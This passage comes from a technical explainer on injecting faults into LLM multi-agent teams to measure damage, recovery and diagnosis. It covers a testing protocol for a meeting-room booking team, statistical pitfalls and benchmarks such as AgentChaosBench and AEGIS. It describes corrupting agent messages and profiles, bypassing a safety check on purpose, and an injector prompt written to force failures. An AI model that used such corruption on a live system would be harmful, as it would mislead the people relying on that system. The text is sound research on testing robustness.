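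AutoTransform lasts for a whole run, so a comparison with one corrupted message varies both the kind of fault and its duration. The tester can make the agent fault brief by restoring the worker's original profile after its first report. The worker still has that report in its memory, but that is part of the difference between an agent that made an error and one whose message was changed on the way. The tester can make the message fault last by corrupting the same number of later reports from a healthy worker.

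How long a single alteration lasts depends on where the software stores it. Woo and colleagues rewrote tool errors only in the request sent to the model. The agent's history kept the original, so the model received the rewritten version once. If the tester instead alters a report before the verifier saves it, every later call to the verifier's model will include the false version. Counting the model calls that include the altered text would show whether two faults described as "one message" lasted equally long.

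### How easy the error is to notice

Obvious errors from AutoInject sometimes raised a team's score by prompting teammates to check the work, while AutoTransform's subtler errors almost never did. If AutoInject does less harm than AutoTransform, it may be because its errors are easier to see.

One remedy is to test the errors before using them. The tester shows each false report to a separate verifier outside the team and records how often it flags an error. If the verifier flags 60% of the errors for one fault and 30% for the other, the tester can choose a subset of errors for which the two rates are similar. The test should also include healthy reports, because a verifier that flags everything would otherwise appear accurate.

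The position of an error in the conversation can affect whether it is detected, even when its text stays the same. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) showed this by moving a false claim out of an agent's own thoughts. The researchers even treated a user message that began with "Wait" as a separate condition from one that contained only the claim.

Agent and message faults should therefore look identical to the receiver. To check their own software in a similar way, Woo and colleagues built 270 test cases from real coding conversations and confirmed that the rewritten conversations matched their study's versions byte for byte. A tester can run the same byte-for-byte check on the complete input to the verifier's model.

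Labels that help researchers identify injected faults can also reveal those faults to the system being tested. Iannillo and colleagues attach a header to injected responses so that logging software can distinguish them from real faults. Such a header must not reach the model. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests whether faults can be diagnosed from records of a run. The researchers removed all markers before the diagnosis and kept the answers in a separate file.

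### The model that writes the errors

On GPT-4o, AutoTransform did more damage than AutoInject in Huang and colleagues' experiments but less in the trust-management study by He, Dai and colleagues. The studies differed in topology and tasks, which could explain the disagreement. Another possible cause is that Huang and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 to write AutoInject's errors.

Jia and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the injector for every team, which keeps the injector constant. But an agent with a faulty profile still writes its own errors, so the errors in the faulty-agent and faulty-message tests can come from different models. A faulty twin avoids this because it runs on the same model as the worker and its report is used in both tests.

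If a twin is impractical, the tester can run all four combinations of two injector models and two team models. If AutoInject does more damage when the stronger model writes the errors, whichever model the team uses, the injector explains at least part of the result.

### One instrument for both kinds of fault

Using different fault-injection tools can introduce differences unrelated to the faults themselves. AgentChaos alters the model provider's replies but not the messages between agents. Zhou and colleagues' interceptor handles those messages but not the provider's requests and replies. llmmas-otel, a tool from August 2026, covers both. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues describe it in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*.

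The tool can inject a fault at four points:

| Injection point | Available faults |
|---|---|
| Model call | Delay, rate limit, timeout, network error, malformed response |
| Tool call | Delay, missing tool, timeout, malformed response |
| Sending a message | Delay, loss, truncation |
| Receiving a message | Delay, loss |

A developer marks the relevant points in an existing team's code and runs the task once without a fault. A rule then specifies the fault and its target, such as "truncate the worker's message to the verifier during the search phase". The tool applies the rule when the task runs again, with no further change to the code.

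llmmas-otel also records each run as a trace, a timeline of the phases, agent steps, messages, model calls and tool calls. A delayed message appears at the same place in the trace as it would in a clean run, with a note of the fault and the rule behind it. The tester can therefore confirm that the fault took effect and compare the two runs step by step. The tool doesn't make this comparison automatically.

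The tool has no built-in fault that changes a message's meaning or an agent's instructions, but developers can add new faults. The most useful one for this comparison would replace one text with another. The tool could replace the model's response, in which case the worker would treat the false report as its own, or replace the text on sending, in which case the worker would still have the original in its memory. Everything else about the two tests could stay the same.

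Seyedghorban and colleagues tried the tool with one-second delays. They delayed either the first model call in the planning phase or the planner's message to the coder, and ran 30 programming tasks five times in each condition. Their measure, amplification, divides the extra running time by the delay:

amplification = extra running time / injected delay

An amplification of 1 means that a one-second delay made the run one second longer.

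| Team and delay | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Two-agent demonstration, model call | 1.053 | 1.036 |
| Two-agent demonstration, message | 1.295 | 1.390 |
| ChatDev, model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev, message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

In ChatDev, the message delay looks worse than the model delay by the mean but better by the median. A few very long runs probably raised both means. Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that small delays can cascade through a team that exchanges many messages. However, a one-second pause doesn't change the text the agents read, and it is unlikely to add 48 seconds unless it triggers a timeout or a retry. ChatDev's conversations also vary in length from run to run, so much of the extra time may be ordinary variation.

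A second set of clean runs could show whether a measured amplification comes from the injected delay or from ordinary variation between runs. If two clean sets differ by 40 seconds on average, the amplification formula would give 40 even though no delay was injected.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* takes a similar approach with a benchmark called AgentChaosBench. Its faults affect tool calls, model calls, safety checks and interactions between agents. It has 275 runs across five systems, covering ten types of fault and a clean condition that uses the same inputs. If the runs are evenly spread, each system has five runs per condition, which are enough for practising diagnosis but too few to rank agent and message faults.

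### A protocol for the meeting-room team

The protocol proposed below tests whether a false seat count does more harm when it comes from a faulty worker or from a faulty link. It uses the chain of planner, worker, verifier and decider, in which the worker's report has only one receiver, so each fault corrupts one delivery.

1. Prepare a set of booking requests with known answers. Each includes a room that is free and cheap but too small. Choose the models, the measure of success and the number of runs before testing any fault.
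2. Run every request twice without a fault. The second clean run shows how many results change by chance. Woo and colleagues cite variation of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs of agents on SWE-bench Verified.
3. Write a faulty profile that tells the worker to count standing places as seats. Write a sham profile of the same length that tells it to mention the floor.
4. Run a healthy worker and a faulty twin from the same saved state, as in the four-cell experiment.
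5. Check whether the twin's report gives the small room too many seats. If it doesn't, drop the request from every condition and record the share dropped. Both faults lose the same requests, because the check comes before the conditions separate.
6. Continue the run in each condition in the table below. Deliver one report to the verifier at the same time, under the worker's name and in the same format.
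7. Compare the verifier's complete model input under the two faults. Any difference means that the match has failed.
8. Restore the worker's original profile after this report and let the team finish normally. Leave later messages alone.
9. Mix the order of the conditions, so that a busy server or a model update doesn't affect only one of them. Remove all fault labels before anyone scores the results.

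| Condition | Worker left in the team | Report delivered | Retained success (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second clean run | Healthy | Its own | 96% |
| Sham | Sham profile, then restored | Its own | 95% |
| Message fault | Healthy | Faulty twin's | 70% |
| Agent fault | Faulty profile, then restored | Its own | 61% |

In these invented results, the sham profile does little more harm than chance variation would. The false report does far more harm, even when the worker itself is healthy. The remaining 9-point difference between the two faults comes either from what the faulty worker still remembers and has done, such as placing a hold on the Garden Room, or from chance. The more requests the tester runs, the more confidently they can distinguish these two explanations.

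If the team runs on open models, a deterministic engine like the one Woo and colleagues used can remove some of the chance variation, because the same request always produces the same output. But the experiment then captures only one possible response to each request, rather than the range a team would produce in normal use.

The tester can then vary one choice at a time. Corrupting the planner's instruction would test position, corrupting three reports would test persistence, and adding a direct link from the worker to the decider would test topology. With the direct link in place, the tester should run one version in which the false report reaches both the verifier and the decider, and another in which it reaches only the verifier. The first version represents a faulty worker, which would normally mislead both receivers, and the second represents a faulty link, which would affect only one.

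### Faults without an exact match

The protocol works because both faults can produce the same text. Other faults match only in part.

| Agent fault | Message fault | What the tester can match | What remains different |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker is slow | The link is slow | When the report arrives | What the worker can do in the meantime |
| The worker crashes | The link loses one report | The first missing report | Only a healthy worker can send it again |
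| The worker has two conflicting roles | No direct equivalent | The text of one report | The worker may also interfere with the verifier's job |
| The worker picks the wrong recipient | The link misroutes the report | Who receives it | Where the worker believes it went |

A slow agent and a slow link can have the same effect on the receiver. Suppose a worker normally finishes in 20 seconds. In one test, a slow model call makes it finish after 50 seconds. In the other, it finishes on time, but the link holds its report for another 30 seconds. The verifier receives the same report after 50 seconds in both tests.

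If the verifier asks for the report after 40 seconds, a worker behind a slow link can resend it, perhaps by another route, but a slow worker has nothing to send yet. The worker behind the slow link may also have placed a hold on the Long Room after 20 seconds, while the slow worker places its hold after 50. If another customer books the room in between, only the slow worker loses it.

A comparison of a slow agent and a slow link is more useful if the tester matches the report's arrival time, lets the worker act normally, and states how often the team recovered by resending the report and how often it lost the room. Preventing the worker from answering questions or placing holds until the report arrives would make the two delays match more closely, but the test would then leave out the main practical difference between them.

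## Measuring damage and recovery

The protocol for the meeting-room team scores every condition by retained success, the share of tasks solved in a fault-free run that the team still solves with the fault. This score doesn't show what happened during the run. Even a second fault-free run would usually score below 100%, because agents don't solve the same tasks every time.

### What the final result leaves out

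Suppose the worker's report lists both rooms, and a fault changes the Garden Room's 30 seats to 50.

| | Right booking | Wrong booking or none |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier corrects the number | The decider books the Long Room | The check takes so long that another group books the Long Room |
| The verifier accepts the number | The decider happens to prefer the Long Room | The decider books the Garden Room |

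A final score measures whether the team completed its task, but not whether it handled the fault. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, flat teams always succeeded even though an agent had usually accepted wrong evidence. In MAS-FIRE, some tasks failed even after the team had repaired a faulty tool request.

Zhou and colleagues record four things for each run: whether the receiver got the faulty message as intended, whether the team's later work changed because of it, whether anything responded to the fault, and whether the task succeeded. If a fault alters a message's meaning, they count the later work as changed only when another agent accepts or uses the altered information. They don't count a response as a recovery, because a team can respond without finding the whole problem or undoing its effects.

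### Detection, repair and success

Jia and colleagues measure the steps of recovery with three formulas, where f is the type of fault:

occurrence rate: O_f = N_trigger / N_total

local success rate: L_f = N_fixed / N_trigger

success rate: S_f = N_final success / N_trigger

N_total is the number of tasks with an injected fault. N_trigger is the number of these tasks in which the team noticed something wrong and reacted. N_fixed is the number in which the reaction repaired the immediate error, and N_final success is the number in which the team reacted and the task succeeded.

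Suppose a tester injects a fault into each of 100 tasks. The team reacts to the fault in 60 tasks, and of those 60, it repairs the error in 45 and solves 36. Its occurrence rate is 60% (60/100), its local success rate is 75% (45/60) and its success rate is 60% (36/60).

The last two rates ignore the 40 tasks without a reaction. If the team solves 20 of those because the fault was harmless, it solves 56 of the 100 tasks overall. A team that reacts in only 10 tasks and repairs all 10 has a local success rate of 100%, so the three rates need to be read together.

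Jia and colleagues interpret the gap between L_f and S_f as a sign that local repair was not enough. However, the 36 successes may include tasks in which the repair failed but the fault turned out not to matter. If there are 6 of these, the team solved 30 of the 45 tasks it repaired:

success after repair = 30 / 45 ≈ 67%

This figure answers the question more directly, but calculating it requires the repair and the final result for each task, not just the totals.

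The occurrence rate also needs a comparison with the rate in clean runs, because only the difference between the two is evidence of detection. A verifier that questions every report reacts to 100% of both false and correct reports, so the difference is zero.

### Newly solved tasks

Jia and colleagues' definition of their robustness score doesn't make clear whether it counts tasks that the team solved only with the fault. The score matches retained success only if it leaves these tasks out. In the example in the first section, the team solved 80 tasks without the fault and 64 with it, including 4 that it solved only with the fault. The score would be 60 / 80 = 75% without those 4 tasks and 64 / 80 = 80% with them.

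The difference could be large for Camel with GPT-5, which solved about 95 of its 251 tasks in the clean run. If it solved 16 of the other 156 under a fault, counting those 16 would add about 17 points. For MetaGPT with GPT-5, the difference would be small because it failed only about two tasks in the clean run.

The published figures suggest that the denominator includes only cleanly solved tasks. Under Blind Trust, Table-Critic with GPT-5 has an occurrence rate of 100% and a success rate of 6.32%. That success rate matches 22 successes in the 348 cleanly solved tasks, but no whole number of successes in all 400 tasks would give it.

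### How chance imitates damage

Suppose a team has an 80% chance of solving each task, independently in every run. It solves about 80 of 100 tasks in one clean run. In a second clean run, it solves about 64 of those 80, which is a clean-conditional loss of 20% with no fault injected.

Retained success shows an apparent loss because it counts only tasks that the team solved in the first run, some of them by luck. The plain success rate does not show this loss, because the team also solves about 16 of the 20 tasks it failed the first time, for a total of 80.

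Tasks generally differ in difficulty. Let p be the team's chance of solving a given task, and let E stand for the average over all tasks.

1. The expected share of tasks solved in the first run is E[p].
2. If the runs are independent, the chance of solving a given task in both is p × p, so the expected share solved twice is E[p²].
3. Of the tasks solved in the first run, the team therefore solves E[p²] / E[p] again.

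apparent loss = 1 − E[p²] / E[p]

The size of this loss depends on how p varies between tasks. Since E[p²] equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

apparent loss = 1 − E[p] − Var(p) / E[p]

If every task has the same p, the variance is zero and the apparent loss is 1 − E[p]. If the team always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the apparent loss is zero. For Camel with GPT-5, whose clean success rate was 37.8%, the apparent loss can therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 62%. The table gives the upper limit for all the teams in MAS-FIRE, using the success rate from each team's single clean run as the estimate of E[p].

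| Team and model | Clean success | Largest expected loss from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, GPT-5 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| MetaGPT, DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| Table-Critic, GPT-5 | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Table-Critic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 21.7% |
| Camel, GPT-5 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Camel, DeepSeek-V3 | 33.0% | 67.0% |

Chance could therefore explain all of Camel's loss under Critical Information Loss (about a third of its tasks), which weakens the case for MetaGPT's shared message pool. But chance can't explain the results under Blind Trust, where Camel lost every task.

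Repeated runs can show where real agents fall between these limits. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran single coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run but 15.5% in all of five attempts. These figures imply that it would solve between about 20% and 28% of tasks twice in a row, an apparent loss of 18% to 43% from chance alone. Camel's tasks and design are different, but its baseline is similar, so a large chance loss is realistic.

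### Comparing clean runs with clean runs

The remedy is to measure the chance loss and compare the fault with it. One clean run selects the tasks, and the tester then runs those tasks again both with and without the fault. Suppose the second clean run retains 80% of the tasks and the run with the fault retains 60%:

60 / 80 = 75%

The fault therefore removed about a quarter of the successes the team would otherwise have had, not the 40% that retained success alone suggests.

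*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses this design for models that repeatedly process their own output. Each unit has two undisturbed runs and one disturbed run. The researchers compare the disturbed run with one of the undisturbed runs, and compare the two undisturbed runs with each other to measure how often they disagree. Zhou and colleagues repeated each clean condition three times, so their data would also allow a comparison between undisturbed runs. Jia and colleagues ran each condition only once.

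The result of a single extra clean run also depends on chance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes 50 clean and 50 disturbed runs for each of 50 tasks, or 2,500 clean runs alone. That is too expensive for most tests of agent teams, but three to five clean runs per task would be enough to show whether the loss due to chance is closer to 5% or 40%.

Each team needs its own control. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several models and found that results varied on 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model. A control taken from another team could therefore make a team look more fragile or more robust than it is.

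Setting the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most probable next word, does not remove the need for a control. Bjarnason and colleagues found that success rates varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as at the usual settings, and sometimes more. The software that runs a model can introduce small numerical differences, for example when it processes several requests together. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) treats the variation at temperature 0 as a minimum, because ordinary use adds random sampling.

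### Scheduled or applied faults

Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faults, of which 318 never took effect. Leaving those out made little difference to the overall failure rate. Excluding such faults can bias a comparison when they are more common, because a run that ends before the injection point has often already gone wrong.

Suppose the worker gives up before writing a report in 10 of every 100 runs, and these runs always fail. The team solves 80 of 100 tasks with no fault scheduled, and 45 with a fault scheduled for the report.

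| Comparison | Clean | With the fault | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scheduled runs | 80 / 100 = 80% | 45 / 100 = 45% | 35 points |
| Only runs that reach the report, in both conditions | 80 / 90 = 89% | 45 / 90 = 50% | 39 points |
| All clean runs against applied faults only | 80 / 100 = 80% | 45 / 90 = 50% | 30 points |

The first row measures the effect of scheduling a fault, and the second measures the effect of a fault that occurs. Medical researchers call the first analysis "intention to treat". The third row is wrong because it removes the hopeless runs from only one side of the comparison. Clean runs need to pass through the same interceptor, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' study, so that the log records which ones reached the injection point.

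Analyzing only the runs in which a fault took effect can create a misleading difference between agent faults and message faults. If each fault is scheduled for 100 runs, a faulty agent profile applies to all of them because it is in place from the start, but a corrupted report might apply to only 90. If the team solves 45 tasks under each fault, this analysis gives a success rate of 45% for the agent fault and 50% for the message fault, although both did the same damage. Comparing all scheduled runs is therefore safer as the main analysis. The effect of applied faults can be reported next to it, along with the number of faults that never took effect.

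### Paired tests

Running the same tasks under both conditions allows a paired test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed. McNemar's test is the paired test for results that are either success or failure. In the example from the first section, 20 tasks went from success to failure when the fault was added, and 4 went from failure to success. If the fault made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, as they are between two clean runs. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would then be about 0.0015.

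An unpaired test would compare 80 successes in 100 with 64 in 100 and give a p-value of about 0.012. The paired test is more sensitive here because it removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons from a public ranking of models. In the median comparison, a common formula for unpaired data required 2.15 times as many tasks as a paired test.

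To compare an agent fault with a message fault, the tester should pair the two faulty runs of each task and test the difference between them. Testing each fault against a clean run is not enough, because one fault may reach statistical significance and the other narrowly miss it even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a tester wants to detect a 10-point difference between two faults and expects 30% of the pairs to disagree. This means that the team solves 20% of the tasks only under the first fault and 10% only under the second. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84:

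n = (1.96 × √0.30 + 0.84 × √(0.30 − 0.10²))² / 0.10² ≈ 233 tasks

Kotawala uses a slightly simpler formula, with √0.29 in both places, which gives 228. Other assumptions change the number much more:

| Difference to detect | Pairs that disagree | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 30% | 57 |
| 10 points | 15% | 116 |
| 10 points | 30% | 233 |
| 5 points | 30% | 939 |

If a comparison of two faults used only the 95 tasks that Camel solved without injected faults, and the two faults led to different outcomes on 30% of those tasks, it would reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more.

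Comparing two clean runs helps estimate the baseline rate of disagreement. The runs disagree on an expected share of 2 × (E[p] − E[p²]) of tasks, where p is the probability that a clean run succeeds on a given task. If p is 0.8 for every task, that share is 32%, so a disagreement rate of 30% can arise without any fault.

Online sample-size calculators need care when the data are paired. Kotawala describes a shortcut that multiplies the result for unpaired data by one minus the correlation between the paired results. With three of the five formulas and tools tested, this gives about half the correct number. In one example, it gave 515 tasks instead of 1,028.

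### Resampling whole tasks

Three runs on each of 100 tasks do not provide as much information as one run on each of 300 tasks, because the results for one task tend to agree. As *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, points out, treating them as independent makes the error look smaller than it is. With k runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task:

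effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a correlation of ρ = 0.78 between runs of the same task for one model. At that value, 300 runs on 100 tasks would estimate an average score about as precisely as 117 independent runs. For a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between repeated measurements of the difference between conditions, which may be lower. Repeated runs help more when identical runs vary more. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between identical runs accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores.

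The task-clustered bootstrap that Zhou and colleagues use takes this into account:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the runs of each task drawn, in every condition.
3. Calculate the difference between the conditions.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

To test a difference between conditions, they use a sign-flip permutation test. If the conditions were equivalent, each task's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test therefore repeatedly flips the signs of these differences at random and checks how often their average is at least as large as the observed one.

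Tasks from one domain can also resemble each other. Kotawala found that 4 of 9 close pairs in one ranking could not be reliably distinguished, and 6 could not after allowing for groups of related questions. Zhou and colleagues checked for a similar problem by leaving out one domain at a time. The flat teams' advantage over sequential teams stayed between 17.6 and 29.5 points, so it did not depend on a single domain.

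### Many faults, many tests

A study that tests 15 types of fault, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, will often find an effect that isn't there. If the tests are independent:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

Holm's correction, which Zhou and colleagues apply, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, the smallest must be at most 0.05 / 3, the next at most 0.05 / 2 and the last at most 0.05. The procedure stops at the first one that fails. Suppose the values are 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04. The first passes, but 0.03 is above 0.025, so only one of the three effects counts as significant. The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including any they left out of the paper.

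### When a judge counts a warning as an error

Many measures of damage within a run rely on a language model to find errors in the agents' outputs. A preprint from June 2026 reported that when agents shared all their outputs, their hallucination rate rose from 49.2% to 65.8%, and concluded that one agent's error had contaminated the others. Rodrigues (2026) later withdrew this conclusion in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. The preprint's outputs no longer exist, so the evidence for the withdrawal comes from a later version of the experiment.

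In the main task, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip. The tester gave the booking agent the wrong destination and told it to repeat that destination in every update. A judge model checked each output for contradictions of six facts. It found contradictions for 28.9% of facts when the agents worked without messages and 55.4% when every agent received the others' outputs.

But an output can mention a wrong value without asserting it, as in "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona." Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel 1,832 outputs. For each fact, the models recorded whether the output asserted a wrong value itself, attributed it to another source, gave a correct value or did not address the fact. The table shows how much each rate rose when the agents shared their outputs.

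| What counts as an error | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction, original judge | +26.5 points | 22.5 to 30.5 |
| Asserted or attributed, new judges | +20.0 points | 15.2 to 24.7 |
| Asserted only, new judges | −2.1 points | −4.6 to +0.4 |

By majority vote, the new judges found that none of the 50 outputs from the planner and the advisor asserted the wrong destination. Of these, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, and one gave only the right destination.

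A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be without anyone believing the error. The false destination affected two of the six facts, the city and the airport. The planner and the advisor wrote five of the eight outputs the judge scored in each trial. If all five merely mentioned both wrong values:

2/6 × 5/8 ≈ 20.8 points

The observed contribution was 20.4 points, almost the maximum.

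The evidence that sharing spread no errors is weaker than the evidence that the original judge miscounted. The comparison included only ten trials with shared outputs, and no person had yet checked the labels. In 40 new trials per condition, sharing lowered the rate of asserted errors by 5.1 points when an error counted only if both judges found it, but raised the rate by 1.6 points when one judge was enough. With agents running on Llama, 2 of 40 outputs from teammates did assert the wrong destination. All these effects are far smaller than the original effect of 26.5 points.

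A judge of this kind could also bias a comparison of agent and message faults. Suppose a faulty worker tells three teammates that the Garden Room has 50 seats, and each replies that the database lists 30. The judge flags the worker's report and all three replies. If a faulty link instead alters one copy of a healthy worker's report, the judge flags only one reply. The agent fault appears to cause four errors and the message fault one, although no teammate believed the false number in either case. The bias can reverse if a healthy worker keeps disputing the altered number, because the judge flags each correction that repeats it.

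A fairer score would count only the wrong values that receivers assert themselves, and would separately report those they attribute to another source. Otherwise, a team that discusses a false report gets a worse score than one that ignores it, and the same reply counts as detection in one measure and as damage in another. The score would also leave out the faulty worker's own outputs, since the tester put those errors there.

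## Diagnosing faults, and how far injected faults resemble real ones

A tester can measure the damage a fault does by comparing two sets of runs. To repair a team, an engineer has the harder task of working out what went wrong in one run. Suppose the meeting-room team books the Garden Room for 40 people. The log shows that the worker reported 50 seats, the verifier approved the report and the decider made the booking. The engineer could blame the worker for the number, the verifier for not looking the room up, or the link between them.

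*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how errors spread between agents and later appear as misleading symptoms. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure often has several defensible explanations, so a diagnosis method may have no single right answer.

Injection avoids part of this problem because the tester has a record of which fault was injected and where. The tester can give a diagnosis method the log without that record, then score its answer against the record. The record doesn't cover everything that contributed to the failure, such as a verifier that could have caught the error but didn't.

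### AgentChaosBench

*When Agentic Executions Fail* tests diagnosis in this way with its benchmark AgentChaosBench, which is a separate project from AgentChaos. The benchmark's five applications have three to five agents each and produce database queries, books, social media posts, web pages and recruitment materials. It has 275 runs, with 25 for each of the ten faults and 25 without a fault.

In three of the faults, a request from one agent to another times out, arrives about 15 seconds late or goes to the wrong agent. Three similar faults affect tool calls. The other four are a repeated tool call, an altered tool result, an oversized response that fills the model's context, and a safety check that approves a request it should block.

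The researchers compared every faulty run with the clean run of the same input to confirm that the fault had left its intended trace. When it hadn't, they repaired the injector instead of dropping the run, because dropping such runs would have left mostly easy cases.

Five language models then read the logs and ranked the most likely faults. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time, compared with about 9% for a random guess. It named the faulty component correctly in 31% of runs, and both the fault and the component in 22%. Methods tested on AgentChaos identified just over half of the faults, but that tool has only six basic fault types.

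The paper's results can be used to compare tool calls with requests between agents. The table adds up the five models' results and shows how often the right fault was among a model's first three guesses.

| Fault | In a tool call | Between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Error or timeout | 120 of 125 | 88 of 125 |
| 15-second delay | 28 of 125 | 52 of 125 |
| Wrong destination | 12 of 125 | 16 of 125 |
| Total | 160 of 375 (43%) | 156 of 375 (42%) |

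The totals are almost equal, but the result for delays is odd because delays were easier to see in tool calls than between agents. In tool calls, the median increase was 15.0 seconds. Between agents, the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the time the receiving agent takes to do its work varies. The models may have guessed a delay between agents more often, whatever the log contained. For wrong destinations, the models did worse than chance, since a random list of three faults would include the right one 27% of the time.

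These results don't show whether a faulty agent is easier to locate than a faulty message, because all ten faults come from the agents' surroundings rather than an agent's own reasoning, and the paper doesn't break down its location results by fault. *VerifyMAS* (2026), which tests diagnosis of agents' own errors, found that clear violations, such as an agent acting outside its role, were easier to detect than missing coordination or neglected context.

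In both studies, diagnosis seems to depend most on whether the fault leaves visible evidence. An error message from a tool is easy to recognise, but the five models recognised the bypassed safety check in only 3 of 125 attempts, because a wrong approval looks the same as a right one. A report rewritten in transit should be similarly hard to trace unless the log has both the sender's and the receiver's copies.

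Giving the models a clean run as well as the faulty one helped with some faults. Qwen3-14B recognised oversized responses 55 percentage points more often and slow tools 35 points more often. The clean run did not help with bypassed safety checks or altered tool results. An engineer investigating a real failure rarely has a clean run of the same request, so the results without one are closer to practice.

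### Training data from injected errors

With 275 runs, AgentChaosBench is suited to testing diagnosis methods rather than training them. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, built a much larger set of 9,533 failed runs for training. They produced each one in four steps:

1. Run a team on a task at temperature 0, and keep the run if it succeeds.
2. Choose one or more agents, and choose errors for them from a list of 14.
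3. Have a language model produce those errors, either by changing an agent's input or by rewriting its output.
4. Keep the new run only if the team fails, and label it with the chosen agents and errors.

Kong and colleagues instructed the injecting model that the original task "MUST fail due to your injection". But only 34.1% of injections made the team fail in DyLAN, a system that changes which agents interact, compared with 76.5% in a debating team. They left out the runs in which the team did not fail.

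The labels always identify an agent as the source of the fault, even when the injector rewrote a healthy agent's output. A method trained on them has no label for a faulty link. If an interceptor changed a worker's report, the method could at best name the worker.

### Why a set of failures can't measure harm

Keeping only failures makes sense for training, because people will mostly use a diagnosis method on runs that have failed. But it removes the information needed to measure harm. In this invented example, the second fault is three times as harmful as the first:

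| | Wrong seat count | Missing price |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the fault | 300 | 100 |
| Runs that fail | 60 | 60 |
| True failure rate | 20% | 60% |
| Runs in the data set | 60 | 60 |
| Failure rate in the data set | 100% | 100% |

The data set contains 60 failures of each kind and does not show the difference. Restoring the discarded runs would show how often this injector succeeds, but not how much harm an ordinary error does, because the injector was designed to cause failures.

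It also often corrupted several agents at once. In the debating team, it targeted 1.9 of the three agents on average, which usually left fewer healthy agents than faulty ones. This may be why debate looks so fragile here, while the debating team MAD did comparatively well with one faulty debater in the AutoInject experiments.

Selecting failures also affects the labels. The runs contain 2.6 injected errors on average, and the label lists all of them even if one was enough to cause the failure. Some runs may have failed for other reasons. Kong and colleagues rely on temperature 0 to rule this out, but agents' results vary at that setting too. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks would have failed on a second attempt anyway, and 34 fail with injected errors:

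5 / 34 ≈ 15%

Up to 15% of the labels would then identify errors that made no difference. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* uses counterfactual checks to separate symptoms from errors whose correction would have made the run succeed. Removing the injected errors one at a time would check these labels in a similar way.

### From injected failures to real ones

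Kong and colleagues also tested their trained models on Who&When, a set of 184 hand-annotated failures. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-14B before and after training on the injected failures. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of the faults a model reports that are correct with the share of the true faults it finds.

| What the model has to name | Injected failures | Hand-annotated failures |
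|---|---|---|
| The agent | 35.8 → 76.5 | 49.9 → 51.1 |
| The type of error | 20.2 → 27.5 | 1.6 → 9.9 |
| Both together | 5.5 → 16.6 | 0.0 → 4.0 |

Training helped the model name types of error in both injected and hand-annotated failures, though its scores on the hand-annotated ones stayed low. Its score for naming the agent at fault rose by 41 points on injected failures but only about 1 point on hand-annotated ones. Kong and colleagues describe the generalisation as strong, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

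The model may have learned patterns specific to the injector. In MacNet, one of the systems, the injector targeted 3.6 of four agents on average, so accusing an agent at random would be right 90% of the time. Kong and colleagues also found overfitting. After two passes through the training data, scores kept rising on injected failures but fell on hand-annotated ones.

The reported correlation between models' scores for naming the agent on the two sets is 0.71, which suggests that injected failures can at least show which model diagnoses best. However, 5 of the 24 models are versions of one very small model that did badly on both sets. Without those five, the correlation computed from the published scores falls to about 0.37.

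Three experts labelled 100 of the runs, and the injector's labels agreed with theirs almost as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.85). This shows that people can recognise the injected errors, but not that such errors are typical.

The researchers also converted whole transcripts into lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. One distance between injected and real failures was 0.52, compared with 0.49 between two sets of real failures. These distances depend heavily on topic and wording, so successful runs on similar tasks, which the check did not include, might have been just as close to the real failures.

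The 14 types of error come from a taxonomy of real failures that Cemri and colleagues developed from more than 150 tasks. But the injector used each type about equally often, between 1,513 and 2,310 times, so the data set doesn't show how common each type is in real systems.

### Errors that nobody injected

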